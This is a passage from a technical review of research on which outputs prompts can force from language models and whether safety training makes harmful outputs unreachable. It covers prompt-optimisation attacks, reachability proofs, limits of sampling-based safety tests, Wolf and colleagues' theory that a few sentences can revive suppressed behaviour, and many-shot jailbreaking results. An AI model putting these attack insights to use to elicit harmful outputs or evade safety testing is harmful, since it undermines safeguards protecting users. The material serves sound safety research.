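For example, if prompts of up to 10 tokens can produce the target in 97 of every 100 cases, the model is k-ε controllable with k = 10 and ε = 0.03. The same model could have a very different ε on another dataset of targets.

### Steering a model to a chosen token

Bhargava and colleagues measured which outputs a prompt can reach in three open models, Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b. The starting texts were passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and each target was a single token. For prompts of up to three tokens, they built the prompt backwards from the starting text, trying every vocabulary token at each position and keeping the best. For prompts of four, six, eight and ten tokens, they used greedy coordinate gradient search, which uses the model's gradients to choose promising token replacements. They tried short prompts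 before long ones and stopped when one worked.

They chose the targets in three ways. The table shows how often the search found a prompt of at most 10 tokens that made the target the model's greedy choice.

| Target token | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token that actually came next in Wikitext | 97.2% of 5,000 | 98.6% of 5,000 | 97.0% of 500 |
| One of the 75 tokens the model considered likeliest | 89.4% of 1,875 | 85.5% of 1,875 | 85.7% of 750 |
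| A token drawn uniformly from the vocabulary | 46.4% of 616 | not tested | not tested |

The high figures in the first row are not very surprising, because a competent model often already gives the true next token a high probability. Uniformly drawn tokens are more like the outputs that safety training targets, because most of them are very improbable in context, and the search still reached almost half of them.

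Among the uniformly drawn targets that the search reached, tokens near the bottom of the model's original ranking needed about as many prompt tokens as those near the top. A token's original probability helped predict prompt length only for easy targets, because tokens that were already likely enough never needed a long prompt. Bhargava and colleagues conclude that a low likelihood cannot guarantee that an output is unreachable. A low default probability is therefore not enough to infer safety. But these tokens were improbable because they didn't fit the text, and a token that developers have trained a model to avoid might behave differently.

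Longer prompts reached more targets. For the Wikitext targets, the share left unreached fell roughly exponentially with prompt length, so each additional token reduced it by a similar fraction. Bhargava and colleagues don't know whether this pattern continues beyond 10 tokens.

Finding a prompt proves that the target is reachable, but when the search fails, a prompt it did not try may still reach the target. Falcon's vocabulary has about 65,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10⁴⁸ possible ten-token prompts, and the gradient search tried about 26,000 candidates at each length. The figures in the table are therefore lower bounds. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a survey of this field, also warns that k-ε controllability is hard to measure because the space of possible texts is so large and has so little structure.

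The experiments also stopped after one output token. A harmful answer may run to hundreds of tokens, and under greedy decoding the prompt would have to make each one the most likely choice in turn. The models were older base models without safety training, so the results don't show how such training changes the reachable set.

### A limit on one attention layer

A failed search cannot prove that an output is unreachable, so Bhargava and colleagues proved a limit on what a prompt can do to a single self-attention layer, the part of the network where tokens exchange information. They call this result the self-attention control theorem.

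At each position in the text, an attention layer outputs a weighted average of vectors contributed by all the positions. Take one position in the fixed text. Let g be the total unnormalised weight it gives to the fixed text and G the total it gives to the prompt. The output is then

output = [g/(g + G)] · a + [G/(g + G)] · b

where a is what the layer would output without any prompt, and b is the weighted average of the vectors contributed by the prompt.

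Suppose someone wants the output to equal a particular target vector. The part of a that is perpendicular to the target, with length a⊥, then has to be cancelled by b. If the prompt's input vectors have limited length, b also has some maximum length B, so cancellation is possible only if g · a⊥ ≤ G · B. Each prompt token can add at most some amount e^α to G, so k prompt tokens can add at most k · e^α. The target is therefore unreachable whenever

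a⊥ > k · (e^α · B / g)

The constants α and B depend on the layer's weights and on the maximum lengths of the input vectors, so a researcher can calculate the limit without searching through prompts. If the quantity in brackets is 0.1 and a⊥ is 0.5, no prompt of four tokens or fewer can produce the target. The theorem does not settle whether a five-token prompt can. The right-hand side grows in proportion to k, so for any given target the theorem excludes only prompts up to some length.

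A limit on one layer does not carry over to a whole model with dozens of layers. The theorem treats the vectors of the fixed text as constants, but the first attention layer mixes information from the prompt into them, so the second layer receives vectors that the prompt has already changed. Other parts of the network then transform the vectors in ways the theorem does not cover. The theorem also concerns one exact vector, and ruling out that vector doesn't rule out a token, because many different final vectors can make the same token the greedy choice. Bhargava and colleagues describe the case of several layers as an open problem.

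### Estimating the reachable set by sampling

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, developed at Apple, that treats the model as a black box and estimates its reachable set by sampling. The method works for any generative model and includes a guarantee about what the samples could have missed.

The experimenter first chooses a starting text, a probability distribution over inputs, and a measurement to apply to the model's responses. The measurement might be the response's length, a formality score, or a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". The experimenter must group continuous scores into a finite number of bins. The algorithm then draws an input at random, runs the conversation for a set number of turns and records the measured value. After m repetitions, the estimated reachable set consists of the recorded values, with a small margin around each one if the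 score is continuous.

To see how many repetitions are needed, suppose that some label has a probability of at least p on each draw. The chance that m independent draws all miss it is at most (1 − p)^m. If there are N possible labels, the chance of missing any label this common is at most N(1 − p)^m. Requiring this to be no more than δ gives

m ≥ ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p)

The theorem also requires m to be at least N, since finding N different labels takes at least N draws. Cheng and colleagues checked the bound on a formality test, comparing 200 runs of the algorithm with a reference set built from 10,000 responses. The formula gave a sample size of 104, but about 40 samples were enough in practice.

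To estimate which values are reachable from any starting point, they repeat the procedure for many starting texts and keep only the values reached from all of them. In the main experiments, they look for values reachable from at least 90 percent of starting texts. If the individual estimates are accurate, a value below that threshold has less than a 0.3 percent chance of being reached from all of 57 independent starting texts.

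The formality experiments used three small chat models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. Another model wrote the opening of each conversation. The chat model then received a request for a story with a randomly chosen formality between 0 and 1, and a separate neural network scored the result. If the score was wrong, the chat model received an automatic reply with the requested and measured scores, a note that its text was too formal or too informal, and a request to try again, for up to five turns in all.

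Without examples in the prompt, none of the three models covered the full range of formality within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered it by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Cheng and colleagues compared versions of Qwen3 from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that coverage increased with size. Even the largest missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with about 0.33 for random guessing.

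These results depend heavily on the choice of inputs. Cheng and colleagues say they verified that some input could produce the requested formality values, so the failures show only that the tested requests and feedback did not produce those values often enough. In another experiment, they asked for an even or an odd number. SmolLM3-3B was accurate on average but failed the controllability test, which requires both kinds of number to be reachable from nearly all starting texts. A user free to change the wording could presumably get either kind from it.

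### What "unreachable" means in a sampling test

Cheng and colleagues suggest a simple safe/unsafe label as a way to keep the number of samples manageable. With two labels, N is 2, and 95 percent confidence means that δ is 0.05. For p = 0.01, the bound gives

m ≥ ln(0.025) / ln(0.99) ≈ 367.04

so the test needs 368 samples. If none of them is unsafe, the tester can conclude with 95 percent confidence that unsafe responses have a probability below 1 in 100 under the chosen distribution of inputs. For p = 1 in 10,000 the test needs about 37,000 samples, and for one in a million it needs about 3.7 million. A tester who only wants to know about the unsafe label can drop the correction for two labels, which reduces the 368 samples to 299. This is the same calculation that Wu and colleagues used to limit the success probability of a model that had failed every attempt.

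In this kind of test, "unreachable" therefore means "rarer than p under a chosen distribution of inputs". With greedy decoding, only the choice of input is random, so p refers to the share of inputs that lead to the output. If the model also samples its responses, p combines the chance of drawing a suitable input with the chance that the model then gives the output.

An attacker can choose inputs deliberately instead of drawing them from the tester's distribution. Suppose the tester samples from ten million equally likely prompts, and exactly one of them makes the model give a harmful answer under greedy decoding. A test with 368 samples will miss that prompt 99.996 percent of the time, and the tester can correctly conclude that harmful answers have a probability below 1 in 100. Even 3.7 million samples would miss the prompt about 69 percent of the time. But an attacker who knows the prompt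 gets the harmful answer on every attempt.

The gap is much wider for the optimised prompts in Bhargava and colleagues' experiments. If only one ten-token prompt in 10⁴⁸ produced a certain token, no feasible number of random draws would be likely to find that prompt. A gradient search might find it, because each attempt is based on the results of earlier ones.

*Reflections and Fragments* (2026) proves a related result about attacks that split a harmful request across several messages. For any error rate, however small, the paper constructs a case in which a monitor that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe meets that rate on average but fails against an attacker who sends two particular messages. The unsafe conversation can be arbitrarily rare in the test distribution, but an attacker can still choose it deliberately.

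Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not transfer to a new distribution of inputs, a new measurement or a new set of starting texts, and they leave the choice of all three to the user. They mention estimating reachable sets under adversarial inputs as a possible future use. A tester could draw the inputs from an automated attack program, but the guarantee would then cover only that program with the settings used, not a more capable attacker.

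Other methods hold the prompt fixed and calculate how likely the model is to produce something harmful. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) computes a rigorous lower bound on that probability and returns examples of the harmful responses. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) builds a tree of possible continuations, keeps only the most likely tokens at each step and adds up the probability of the branches that end in harmful text. It counts the probability of discarded branches as "unknown", so the total is a lower bound on the probability of harmful text within the chosen length. The paper calls this quantity "harmful reachability", but it measures what repeated sampling from one prompt could produce. A low value for one prompt doesn't rule out a high value for another, as in the model with four outputs.

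### Comparing models before and after safety training

The most direct test of whether safety training shrinks the set of outputs a prompt can reach would be to measure that set in the same model before and after training, using the same targets and search. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to do this. The closest comparisons concern how varied a model's responses are and how easily ordinary prompts can influence them.

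*The Alignment Tax* (2026) compares the pretrained version of Qwen3-14B with the version trained to follow instructions and human preferences. Each version answered the same 200 questions ten times, and the researchers grouped answers with similar wording. The ten answers to a question fell into an average of 9.26 groups for the pretrained model and 3.58 for the trained one. All ten fell into a single group for 1 percent of questions before the training and 28.5 percent after it. The training narrowed what the model tends to produce by default, but ten samples from one prompt cannot show whether a missing answer has become rare or can no longer be produced by any prompt.

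*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) comes closer, because it studies how far material in the prompt can move a model's responses towards a specified perspective. It finds that models lose more of this steerability as training pressure increases, which is evidence that training can weaken the influence of prompts as well as change the default responses. But the study concerns diverse opinions and perspectives, and an unusual prompt might still work as well as before even if ordinary prompts steer the model less.

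Even a direct comparison would be hard to interpret. Suppose a search reached 46 percent of a set of harmful targets before safety training and 20 percent afterwards. Training might have made some targets unreachable, or it might only have made the prompts that reach them harder to find. Researchers could run a longer search on the trained model. If the 20 percent figure rose towards 46, training had mainly made the prompts harder to find. If it stayed at 20, they still wouldn't know whether a better search could close the gap.

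The sampling method would allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers could test the model on the same distribution of inputs before and after safety training. If unsafe responses were common before training and absent from 3.7 million samples afterwards, researchers could say with 95 percent confidence that training had reduced the probability of an unsafe response to below one in a million for that distribution. This would be strong evidence about users whose prompts resemble the distribution, but it would not show whether an attacker could still find a prompt that produces an unsafe response.

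## Whether every output has some input that produces it

Soatto and colleagues postulated, without proof, that every meaningful sentence is a model's response to some input. Jiang and Haghtalab later proved that the standard building block of modern language models can produce every possible output vector, whatever weights training has given it. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, prove that a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, can produce only a finite number of texts under greedy decoding, so almost all long texts are unreachable. The two proofs are compatible because they allow different inputs and concern different kinds of output. Neither shows that safety training has made a harmful answer unreachable.

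### A proof that every output vector is reachable

A transformer passes its input vectors, each several hundred or several thousand numbers long, through a stack of blocks. Most current models use pre-layer normalisation, in which each part of a block computes

g(x) = x + f(LN(x))

Here x is the incoming vector, f is the trained part (attention or a small feed-forward network), and LN is layer normalisation, which rescales x to a standard size.

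To prove that g is surjective, take any target vector y. We need an x for which x + f(LN(x)) = y, which we can rearrange as

x = y − f(LN(x))

We need a fixed point of F(x) = y − f(LN(x)), meaning a vector that F leaves unchanged. However long x is, LN(x) has a limited length. Since f is continuous, its output on such vectors has some maximum length M, so F(x) is never longer than ‖y‖ + M. F therefore maps the ball of radius ‖y‖ + M + 1 around the origin into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, every continuous function from a ball to itself has a fixed point. That point satisfies x = y − f(LN(x)), so g(x) = y.

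For example, suppose the input and output are single numbers, the trained part can add or subtract at most 3, and we want an output of 10. An input of 7 gives at most 10 and an input of 13 gives at least 10, so some input from 7 to 13 gives exactly 10. Training can change which input works, or change the limit of 3, but some input will still produce 10.

The proof extends to whole sequences of vectors, and a stack of surjective blocks is itself surjective. The proof holds for any weights, including those of a pretrained model, the same model after safety training, and an untrained network with random weights. The theorem therefore cannot show whether safety training removed any knowledge.

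The proof depends on adding x back at the end. Jiang and Haghtalab show that without this step, attention and simple feed-forward networks can fail to be surjective for a substantial range of weights. For example, a common feed-forward network replaces negative intermediate values with zero. If all the weights from those values to one output coordinate are positive, that coordinate can never fall below a fixed number. In plain attention, under some weight settings, a token's attention to itself shrinks as its vector grows. If the first output vector is short, the second then cannot be very long.

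These gaps don't necessarily make a network safer. Jiang and Haghtalab note that a network that is not surjective may still be able to produce every harmful output and miss only harmless ones.

### From vectors to tokens

Someone who can produce any final vector can usually make any chosen token the most probable by producing a long vector in the direction of that token's output vector.

Jiang and Haghtalab tried this on GPT-2. Their targets were 20 sentences of 7 to 37 words from 2025 *New York Times* articles, which GPT-2 could not have seen in training, and 25 strings of 2 to 50 random words. They used gradient descent to find one input vector for each output position, with 200 steps per vector. The search succeeded for all 45 targets and took about ten seconds per token.

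The researchers did not give GPT-2 a prompt to continue. They supplied a new vector at every position, chosen to produce the next piece of a text they already had. The information came from the input, as it does when a model is asked to copy a pasted page. Jiang and Haghtalab argue that in copyright disputes, a model's ability to output a protected sentence is therefore weak evidence that it learned the sentence in training, especially if the input was unusual.

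Even someone who can choose the final vector cannot reach the few tokens mentioned earlier, whose output vectors are weighted averages of other tokens' vectors. *Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) describes such a vector as inside the convex hull of the others, the smallest convex shape that contains them all.

This problem can arise because models have far more tokens than dimensions. A typical translation model represents about 30,000 tokens with vectors of about 1,000 numbers each. But having few dimensions doesn't force any token into the interior. Even in two dimensions, any number of points can lie on a circle, and every one of them is a corner of their convex hull. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) finds that the small dimension restricts which probability distributions a model can express, but does not in itself restrict which token can rank first.

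Demeter and colleagues found the effect in small language models of an older type. In one model with 50-dimensional vectors, their approximate test classed 6,155 words as interior. They also measured each word's peak probability, the highest it reached anywhere in the training text. The 500 highest peaks averaged 0.004 percent among interior words and 44 percent among other words. With 200 dimensions, the test found only 2,064 interior words.

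*Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* introduced an exact test. For token t to rank first, some final vector x must satisfy

(wᵢ − wₜ) · x + (bᵢ − bₜ) < 0 for every other token i

where w is a token's output vector and b is a constant added to its logit. Each inequality confines x to one side of a plane, and a standard optimisation method called linear programming can determine whether any x satisfies them all.

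In all seven language models tested, including GPT-2, every token could rank first. Thirteen of 143 translation models, all from one family, had tokens that could not. These were mostly single characters and encoding artefacts, and only two were recognisable word stems. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports that the same check found no such tokens in two more transformer language models. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, rely on this evidence to assume that a model can produce every output, but concede that the assumption may fail in theory.

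These tokens are easier to find than they used to be, because a customer can identify them from a model's outputs alone, according to *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). But they would make a poor safeguard even if developers created them on purpose, because blocking a token does not block a word, let alone a behaviour. One of the two stems was "erecti", the start of "erection", and a translation model that cannot choose that token can still spell the word with others.

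### What the surjectivity theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes a free choice of input vectors, which a person typing into a chat window does not have. Sutter and colleagues point out that the set of possible texts is countable, meaning that they could be listed one after another. Vectors of real numbers can't be listed this way, so token prompts must miss almost all output vectors. This doesn't make any particular token unreachable, because a whole region of final vectors gives the same greedy choice. But nobody has proved that each such region contains the final vector of some token prompt.

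The theorem also doesn't cover how chatbots generate text. The user chooses the prompt, and the model continues from its own earlier output, which the user cannot set directly. Jiang and Haghtalab analyse a simplified version in which the network produces one vector, receives it back as the next input, and produces another. Each block adds only a vector of limited length to its input, so the final output at any position is within some fixed distance C of the input at that position. The two generated vectors can therefore never be more than C apart, whatever the prompt or the weights.

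The limit that Jiang and Haghtalab call "arguably reassuring" excludes some pairs of vectors but not pairs of tokens. If we ignore any constants added to the logits, the top-ranked token depends on the final vector's direction but not its length. Very short vectors can therefore select any token that is able to rank first, and two very short vectors are always close together. So for any two such tokens, some permitted pair of vectors selects one and then the other. Whether any prompt produces that pair is an open question.

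Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't provide a way to find the input. The search might take too much computation in the worst case. Jiang and Haghtalab reply that worst-case difficulty doesn't guarantee safety, since attackers need to succeed only some of the time. Their GPT-2 search was quick, but it used the model's weights and unrestricted input vectors, so it doesn't show how hard the search would be with text alone.

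The theorem applies more directly to systems that take in continuous data. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that in one common design for robot control, which receives a new observation before each action, almost every sequence of actions has some sequence of observations that produces it. The proof assumes that the observations can be any vectors, but a real camera may not be able to produce all of them. They prove a similar result for image generators that turn random noise into a picture without adding more randomness along the way. In these generators, every picture has some starting noise that produces it.

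The paper concludes that safety training alone is not a sufficient defence for language models and that developers also need filters. Filters may be needed, but the theorem gives limited support for this conclusion. It doesn't cover typed prompts or generated replies, and it would also hold for a model that contained no dangerous information.

### A limit on how many texts a prompt can produce

Meyer and colleagues start from the fact that computers store numbers with limited precision. They assume that a network cannot distinguish input vectors that fall within the same small cube of side ε, and that every coordinate lies between −r and r. Each coordinate then has at most 1 + 2r/ε distinguishable values. A prompt of m vectors with d coordinates each has dm coordinates in all, so the number of prompts the network can tell apart is at most

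(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

Under greedy decoding, each of these prompts has a single continuation, so prompts of this length can produce at most as many different texts as there are prompts.

With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vⁿ texts of n tokens. Some of them must be out of reach once Vⁿ exceeds the number of distinguishable prompts, which happens when

n > m · d · ln(1 + 2r/ε) / ln V

The maximum length at which every text could still be reachable thus grows in proportion to the length of the prompt. Beyond that length, each extra token divides the largest share of texts that could be reachable by V, so the share soon becomes negligible. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, had already proved a related linear limit on how many question-and-answer pairs a prompt can make a transformer memorise.

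Pythia-160M, a small open model, has vectors of 768 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. Meyer and colleagues measured r at about 64 and set ε at 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001. With these values, the formula gives a limit of about 836 tokens of text per prompt vector. This is compatible with the result of Jiang and Haghtalab, who supply one free vector for every token of output, because the limit takes effect only when the output is hundreds of times longer than the prompt.

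To test the prediction, Meyer and colleagues froze each model's weights and optimised a soft prompt, a series of freely chosen vectors, to make greedy decoding reproduce a target text exactly. They used one to five vectors, with 20 targets for each combination of prompt length and text length. Some targets were book passages and others were random tokens. For each number of vectors, the success rate stayed high up to a certain text length and then dropped sharply. The text length at which half the targets were reproduced grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of vectors. Book passages were reachable at greater lengths than random strings, probably because a model can predict much of a natural text without help from the prompt.

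The table compares the predicted number of tokens per vector with the number measured on book passages. A ratio of 1 would mean the prediction was exact. The refined estimate takes into account that real vectors fill only part of the available space and that some tokens are the top choice over a much larger region than others.

| Model | Predicted ÷ measured, basic formula | Predicted ÷ measured, refined estimate |
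|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 9.2 | 6.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 9.8 | 6.0 |
| Pythia-1B | 7.8 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 14.1 | 7.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 20.4 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14.3 | 10.7 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 11.5 | 8.8 |

For Pythia-160M, the basic ratio implies that each vector could in practice encode about 90 tokens. The paper's abstract describes the limit as tight to within a factor of 10. This is true of the refined estimate for five of the seven models, but of the basic formula for only three. That is still close for a formula that uses only a few facts about each model. Some of the gap may come from the search, because an optimiser can fail to find a soft prompt that exists.

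Meyer and colleagues also prove a limit that holds for prompts of any length. The proof needs a stronger assumption, roughly that a transformer cannot distinguish two prompts, even of different lengths, if their vectors have nearly the same overall distribution. For Pythia-160M, texts must be longer than 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ tokens before this limit guarantees that some are unreachable, so it is irrelevant in practice.

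In one experiment, models were trained to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens, and their accuracy collapsed on strings beyond some greater length. But this shows only that one kind of prompt stopped working, and another prompt might still have produced the same strings.

### Why the unreachable strings give no protection

For prompts made of tokens, counting gives a much lower limit. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens and 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 20 tokens. Greedy decoding gives each prompt one output, so these prompts can reach at most one in every 10⁵⁰ of the 20-token strings. The limit applies to any program that always gives the same output for the same input, so it requires no assumptions about the network.

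Nearly all of the strings excluded by this restriction are noise. Suppose that about 30 tokens would make sense at each position in a sensible text. There would then be 30²⁰, or about 3.5 × 10²⁹, sensible strings of 20 tokens. The ten-token prompts outnumber them by more than 10²⁰ to one, so the count doesn't rule out that every sensible string is reachable, including every harmful one.

Pretraining makes a model's outputs resemble real text, so the reachable strings are far from a random selection. A random selection would almost certainly leave out the harmful strings, along with every other sensible sentence. The soft-prompt experiments also suggest that the selection isn't random, since book passages stayed reachable at lengths where random strings did not.

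The simple count depends only on the size of the vocabulary and the lengths of the prompt and output, so safety training doesn't change it. The formula for soft prompts also depends on the number of coordinates, their precision and their range, and safety training could change only the range. A model that refuses every harmful request can therefore have the same limit as one that complies with all of them. Once the prompt is as long as the output, the simple count no longer rules out any outputs, because there are at least as many possible prompts as outputs.

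A harmful behaviour is much harder to exclude than a single string. If a set of instructions has 100 places where either of two words would do, it has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, or about 10³⁰. To exclude the behaviour, safety training would have to make every version unreachable, along with every other way of explaining the same thing.

These limits apply to greedy decoding, and a string that is never the greedy output can still turn up in sampling. Meyer and colleagues note that its probability is then at most one half under any prompt. If a string had a probability above one half, each of its tokens would too, because the string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and none of those can exceed 1. Each token would then be the most probable one at its position, and greedy decoding would produce the string.

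The same reasoning holds for top-k sampling, which doesn't change the order of the tokens it keeps. Meyer and colleagues also apply the limit to beam search, which compares several partial texts and returns the most probable complete one, but the limit doesn't hold there. Suppose a model's first token is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Ten continuations are equally likely after A, while C is certain after B. Greedy decoding starts with A, but a beam search that keeps two partial texts returns BC every time.

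A probability ceiling of one half is far too high for a safeguard. If a harmful string had a probability of 0.4 under some prompt, greedy decoding might never produce it, but a user who sampled five responses would have a 92 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

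## How long a prompt must be to bring back a suppressed behaviour

Counting arguments treat all strings alike, so they can't show how long an attacker's prompt must be to bring back a behaviour that safety training has made rare. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) derived a formula for this length in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, treats a safety-trained model as a mixture of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved text generator. If that description is right, a few sentences can make the ill-behaved generator dominate, however small its initial weight.

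### Sentences as evidence

Wolf and colleagues give every sentence a score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness. They judge a model by the average score of the next sentence it writes. They then write the model's probability for a whole text s as

P(s) = α P₋(s) + (1 − α) P₊(s)

Here P₋ is the ill-behaved component, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved component before any prompt. It is as if a single biased coin flip decided which component would write the entire text. The text so far is then evidence about how the coin landed. If w is the weight of the ill-behaved component after a prompt s, Bayes' rule gives

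w/(1 − w) = [α/(1 − α)] · [P₋(s)/P₊(s)]

The theorem assumes that the two components stay different enough to tell apart. In text sampled from P₋, the logarithm of the ratio between each new sentence's probability under P₋ and under P₊ must average more than some constant β. (This β is unrelated to the β of the KL penalty.) Over n sentences, the logarithms add up to more than βn on average. At least one text must reach that average, so some prompt s of n sentences has P₋(s)/P₊(s) greater than e^(βn). Each sentence of that prompt multiplies the odds of the ill-behaved component by about e^β.

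Scores range from −1 to +1, so the model's average score can exceed that of P₋ by at most 2(1 − w), which is less than (2/α)e^(−βn). We want this gap to be smaller than some small number ε. Wolf and colleagues use a slightly looser constant than this calculation needs, and arrive at a length of

n = (1/β) · [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

If the average score of P₋ is never above a negative number γ, some prompt of this length brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε.

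Suppose α is 1.1 in 100,000, the harmful answer's default probability in the earlier KL-penalty example, and let ε be 0.1 and β be 5. The formula then gives a length of (11.4 + 2.3 + 1.4)/5, or about three sentences. Each sentence multiplies the odds of the ill-behaved component by 148, so its weight rises from 0.001 percent to 0.16 percent after one sentence, 20 percent after two and 97 percent after three. Because the length depends on the logarithm of α, further suppression adds little to it. Reducing α to one in a billion raises the length to about five sentences, and even an α of 10⁻⁸⁷ raises it only to 41.

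The example uses an output's probability as α, but α is the weight of a whole component. A component with a weight of one in a hundred might give a particular harmful text a probability of one in a billion. That text would be extremely rare, but α would still be one in a hundred, and the formula would give a prompt length of less than two sentences. A tester also can't take the rate of harmful answers to a request as α, because the request is itself a prompt and has already shifted the weights.

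The same reasoning extends to some common safeguards, with a few more assumptions about how the components differ. A system prompt (instructions the developer puts before the user's text) counts as evidence for the well-behaved component, so the attacker's prompt must grow in proportion to it. In a conversation, the model's own refusals have the same effect, and the user has to outweigh those too. Best-of-N selection, in which the developer samples N responses and shows only the best, fails only if all N are bad. To overcome it, the attacker needs only log(N)/β more sentences, or 1.4 for a thousand samples when β is 5.

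### The experiment on Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat, an open model from Meta with preference training. Nobody knows how to extract the components from a real model, so they approximated P₋ by fine-tuning a model on statements expressing an undesirable trait, such as disagreeableness. They then used the fine-tuned model to generate prompts for the chat model.

As the theory predicts, the KL divergence between the stand-in and the chat model shrank as the prompts got longer. Fitting a line to the first three sentences gave a log(1/α)/β of 3, which implies that behaviour should change after about three sentences. The researchers sampled 32 responses after each sentence of ten prompts and labelled them by hand. Good responses gave way to bad ones at a similar length. Adding the default system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. Across the behaviours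 they studied, the researchers estimated β at between 5 and 20 and log(1/α) at between 18 and 30, which corresponds to weights between about one in 66 million and one in ten trillion.

This result depended on the prompt format. In the runs that changed the chat model's behaviour, the stand-in's statements were separated by markers like those that Llama 2 uses around a user's instructions. With line breaks instead, the chat model stayed well behaved, and its divergence from the stand-in remained at about 20 per sentence. If that stand-in had been a component of the chat model, two sentences should have been enough to change the model's behaviour, even with a log(1/α) of 30. The experiment shows that a few sentences can undo a model's training on a mild personality trait, but it is weak evidence that the model is a mixture of the kind the theorem describes.

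Wolf and colleagues also estimated β at 1 to 2 for the pretrained version of the model, about a fifth of the chat model's value. They conjecture that preference training lowers α but raises β, which would make the suppressed behaviour rarer by default but easier to bring back. For instance, suppose training cut α from one in 10 to one in 100,000. With β fixed at 1, the guaranteed length would grow from 6 sentences to 15, but if β rose to 5, it would shrink to 3. The evidence is thin because it covers two behaviours, and the pretrained model's prompts had line breaks while the chat model's had instruction markers.

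### Rare outputs without an ill-behaved component

Wolf and colleagues argue that a language model is naturally a mixture because its training text came from many sources, some of them ill-behaved. This is plausible for a pretrained model, but safety training adjusts the network's weights directly, and the result need not still be a mixture of the same sources. Wolf and colleagues also found that simple classifiers could use the model's internal vectors to separate desirable from undesirable statements, with an average accuracy of 95 percent over 100 behaviours. So the model represents the difference, but it could do that without being a mixture.

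A model can give harmful answers without being a mixture that includes a mostly harmful component. Imagine a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a harmful answer on each turn, whatever the conversation has contained. Harmful answers are possible under every prompt, but no prompt makes them more likely. Suppose this model did include a component, with weight α, that had at least a 90 percent chance of giving a harmful answer on each turn, whatever came before. The model would then give n harmful answers in a row with probability at least α · 0.9ⁿ. The actual probability is 0.001ⁿ, so α could be no larger than (1/900)ⁿ. This holds for every n, so α must be zero.

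Softmax gives every string a probability above zero, but it doesn't guarantee that α is above zero, and the theorem has no consequences if α is zero. Safety training could therefore, in principle, stop long prompts from bringing back a behaviour while leaving every harmful output possible. Perfect training under a KL penalty would come close to this, because it cuts the odds of a harmful answer by the same factor for all prompts with the same reward gap, but real training covers only some prompts.

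*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) argues that training which preserves the base model's support may fail to eliminate all harmful outputs, even when combined with filters of limited power. But that argument concerns whether the total probability of harmful outputs can reach zero. A model with α at zero could still give them a nonzero total probability and yet resist every prompt.

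Two other assumptions are less troublesome. The theorem assumes that P₋ stays bad after every possible prompt, but the proof only needs it to stay bad after the particular prompt it constructs. This matters because real sources of bad text can turn good, as when a villain in a novel repents. β may also shrink as the prompt grows, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast. If β were inversely proportional to the square root of the prompt's length, the prompt in the example would need about nine sentences instead of three.

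A more practical limitation is that the theorem covers only the model's next sentence. A model that begins its reply badly may not go on to give a long, correct set of dangerous instructions. Wolf and colleagues suggest scoring paragraphs instead, which would change both α and β.

### A geometric argument for jailbreaks

*Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) argues, without assuming a mixture, that jailbreaks are unavoidable. It holds the harmful topic fixed and lets the attacker change only the wording around it. For each wording, the model assigns probabilities to a list of possible responses, and these probabilities define a point in a space with one coordinate per response. The harmful zone is the set of points where the total probability of harmful responses exceeds some threshold. Since there are usually far more ways to write a harmful response than developers can counter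 with safe ones, this zone fills most of the space, and an attacker who can move the point a short distance can enter it from almost anywhere.

The weakness is in "almost anywhere". The theorem's lower bound on the chance of a jailbreak is 1 − (s × d), where s is the share of the space that is out of the attacker's reach and d is the maximum density of trained models there, relative to an even spread. If s is 1 percent and d is 50, the bound is 50 percent. If d is 100, the bound is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. Safety training is meant to produce this clustering. Su and colleagues also assume that the attacker can move the point by the required distance, so their result doesn't give the prompt length needed.

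They do usefully point out that the KL penalty ties the trained model to a reference model that still gives harmful responses. They replaced the reference model's distribution for each harmful prompt with its distribution for a safer version of the prompt. Adding this change to DPO reduced average attack success from 42 to 37 percent on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and from 28 to 21 percent on 100 requests from another set. The averages cover direct requests and ten kinds of attack.

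### Hundreds of examples in one prompt

The closest real-world counterpart to Wolf and colleagues' prompts is many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested it on models from several companies in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024). Against Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, the attack failed with 5 examples and worked consistently with 256. On questions about malign personality traits, around 128 examples were enough for the attack to work on all five models tested.

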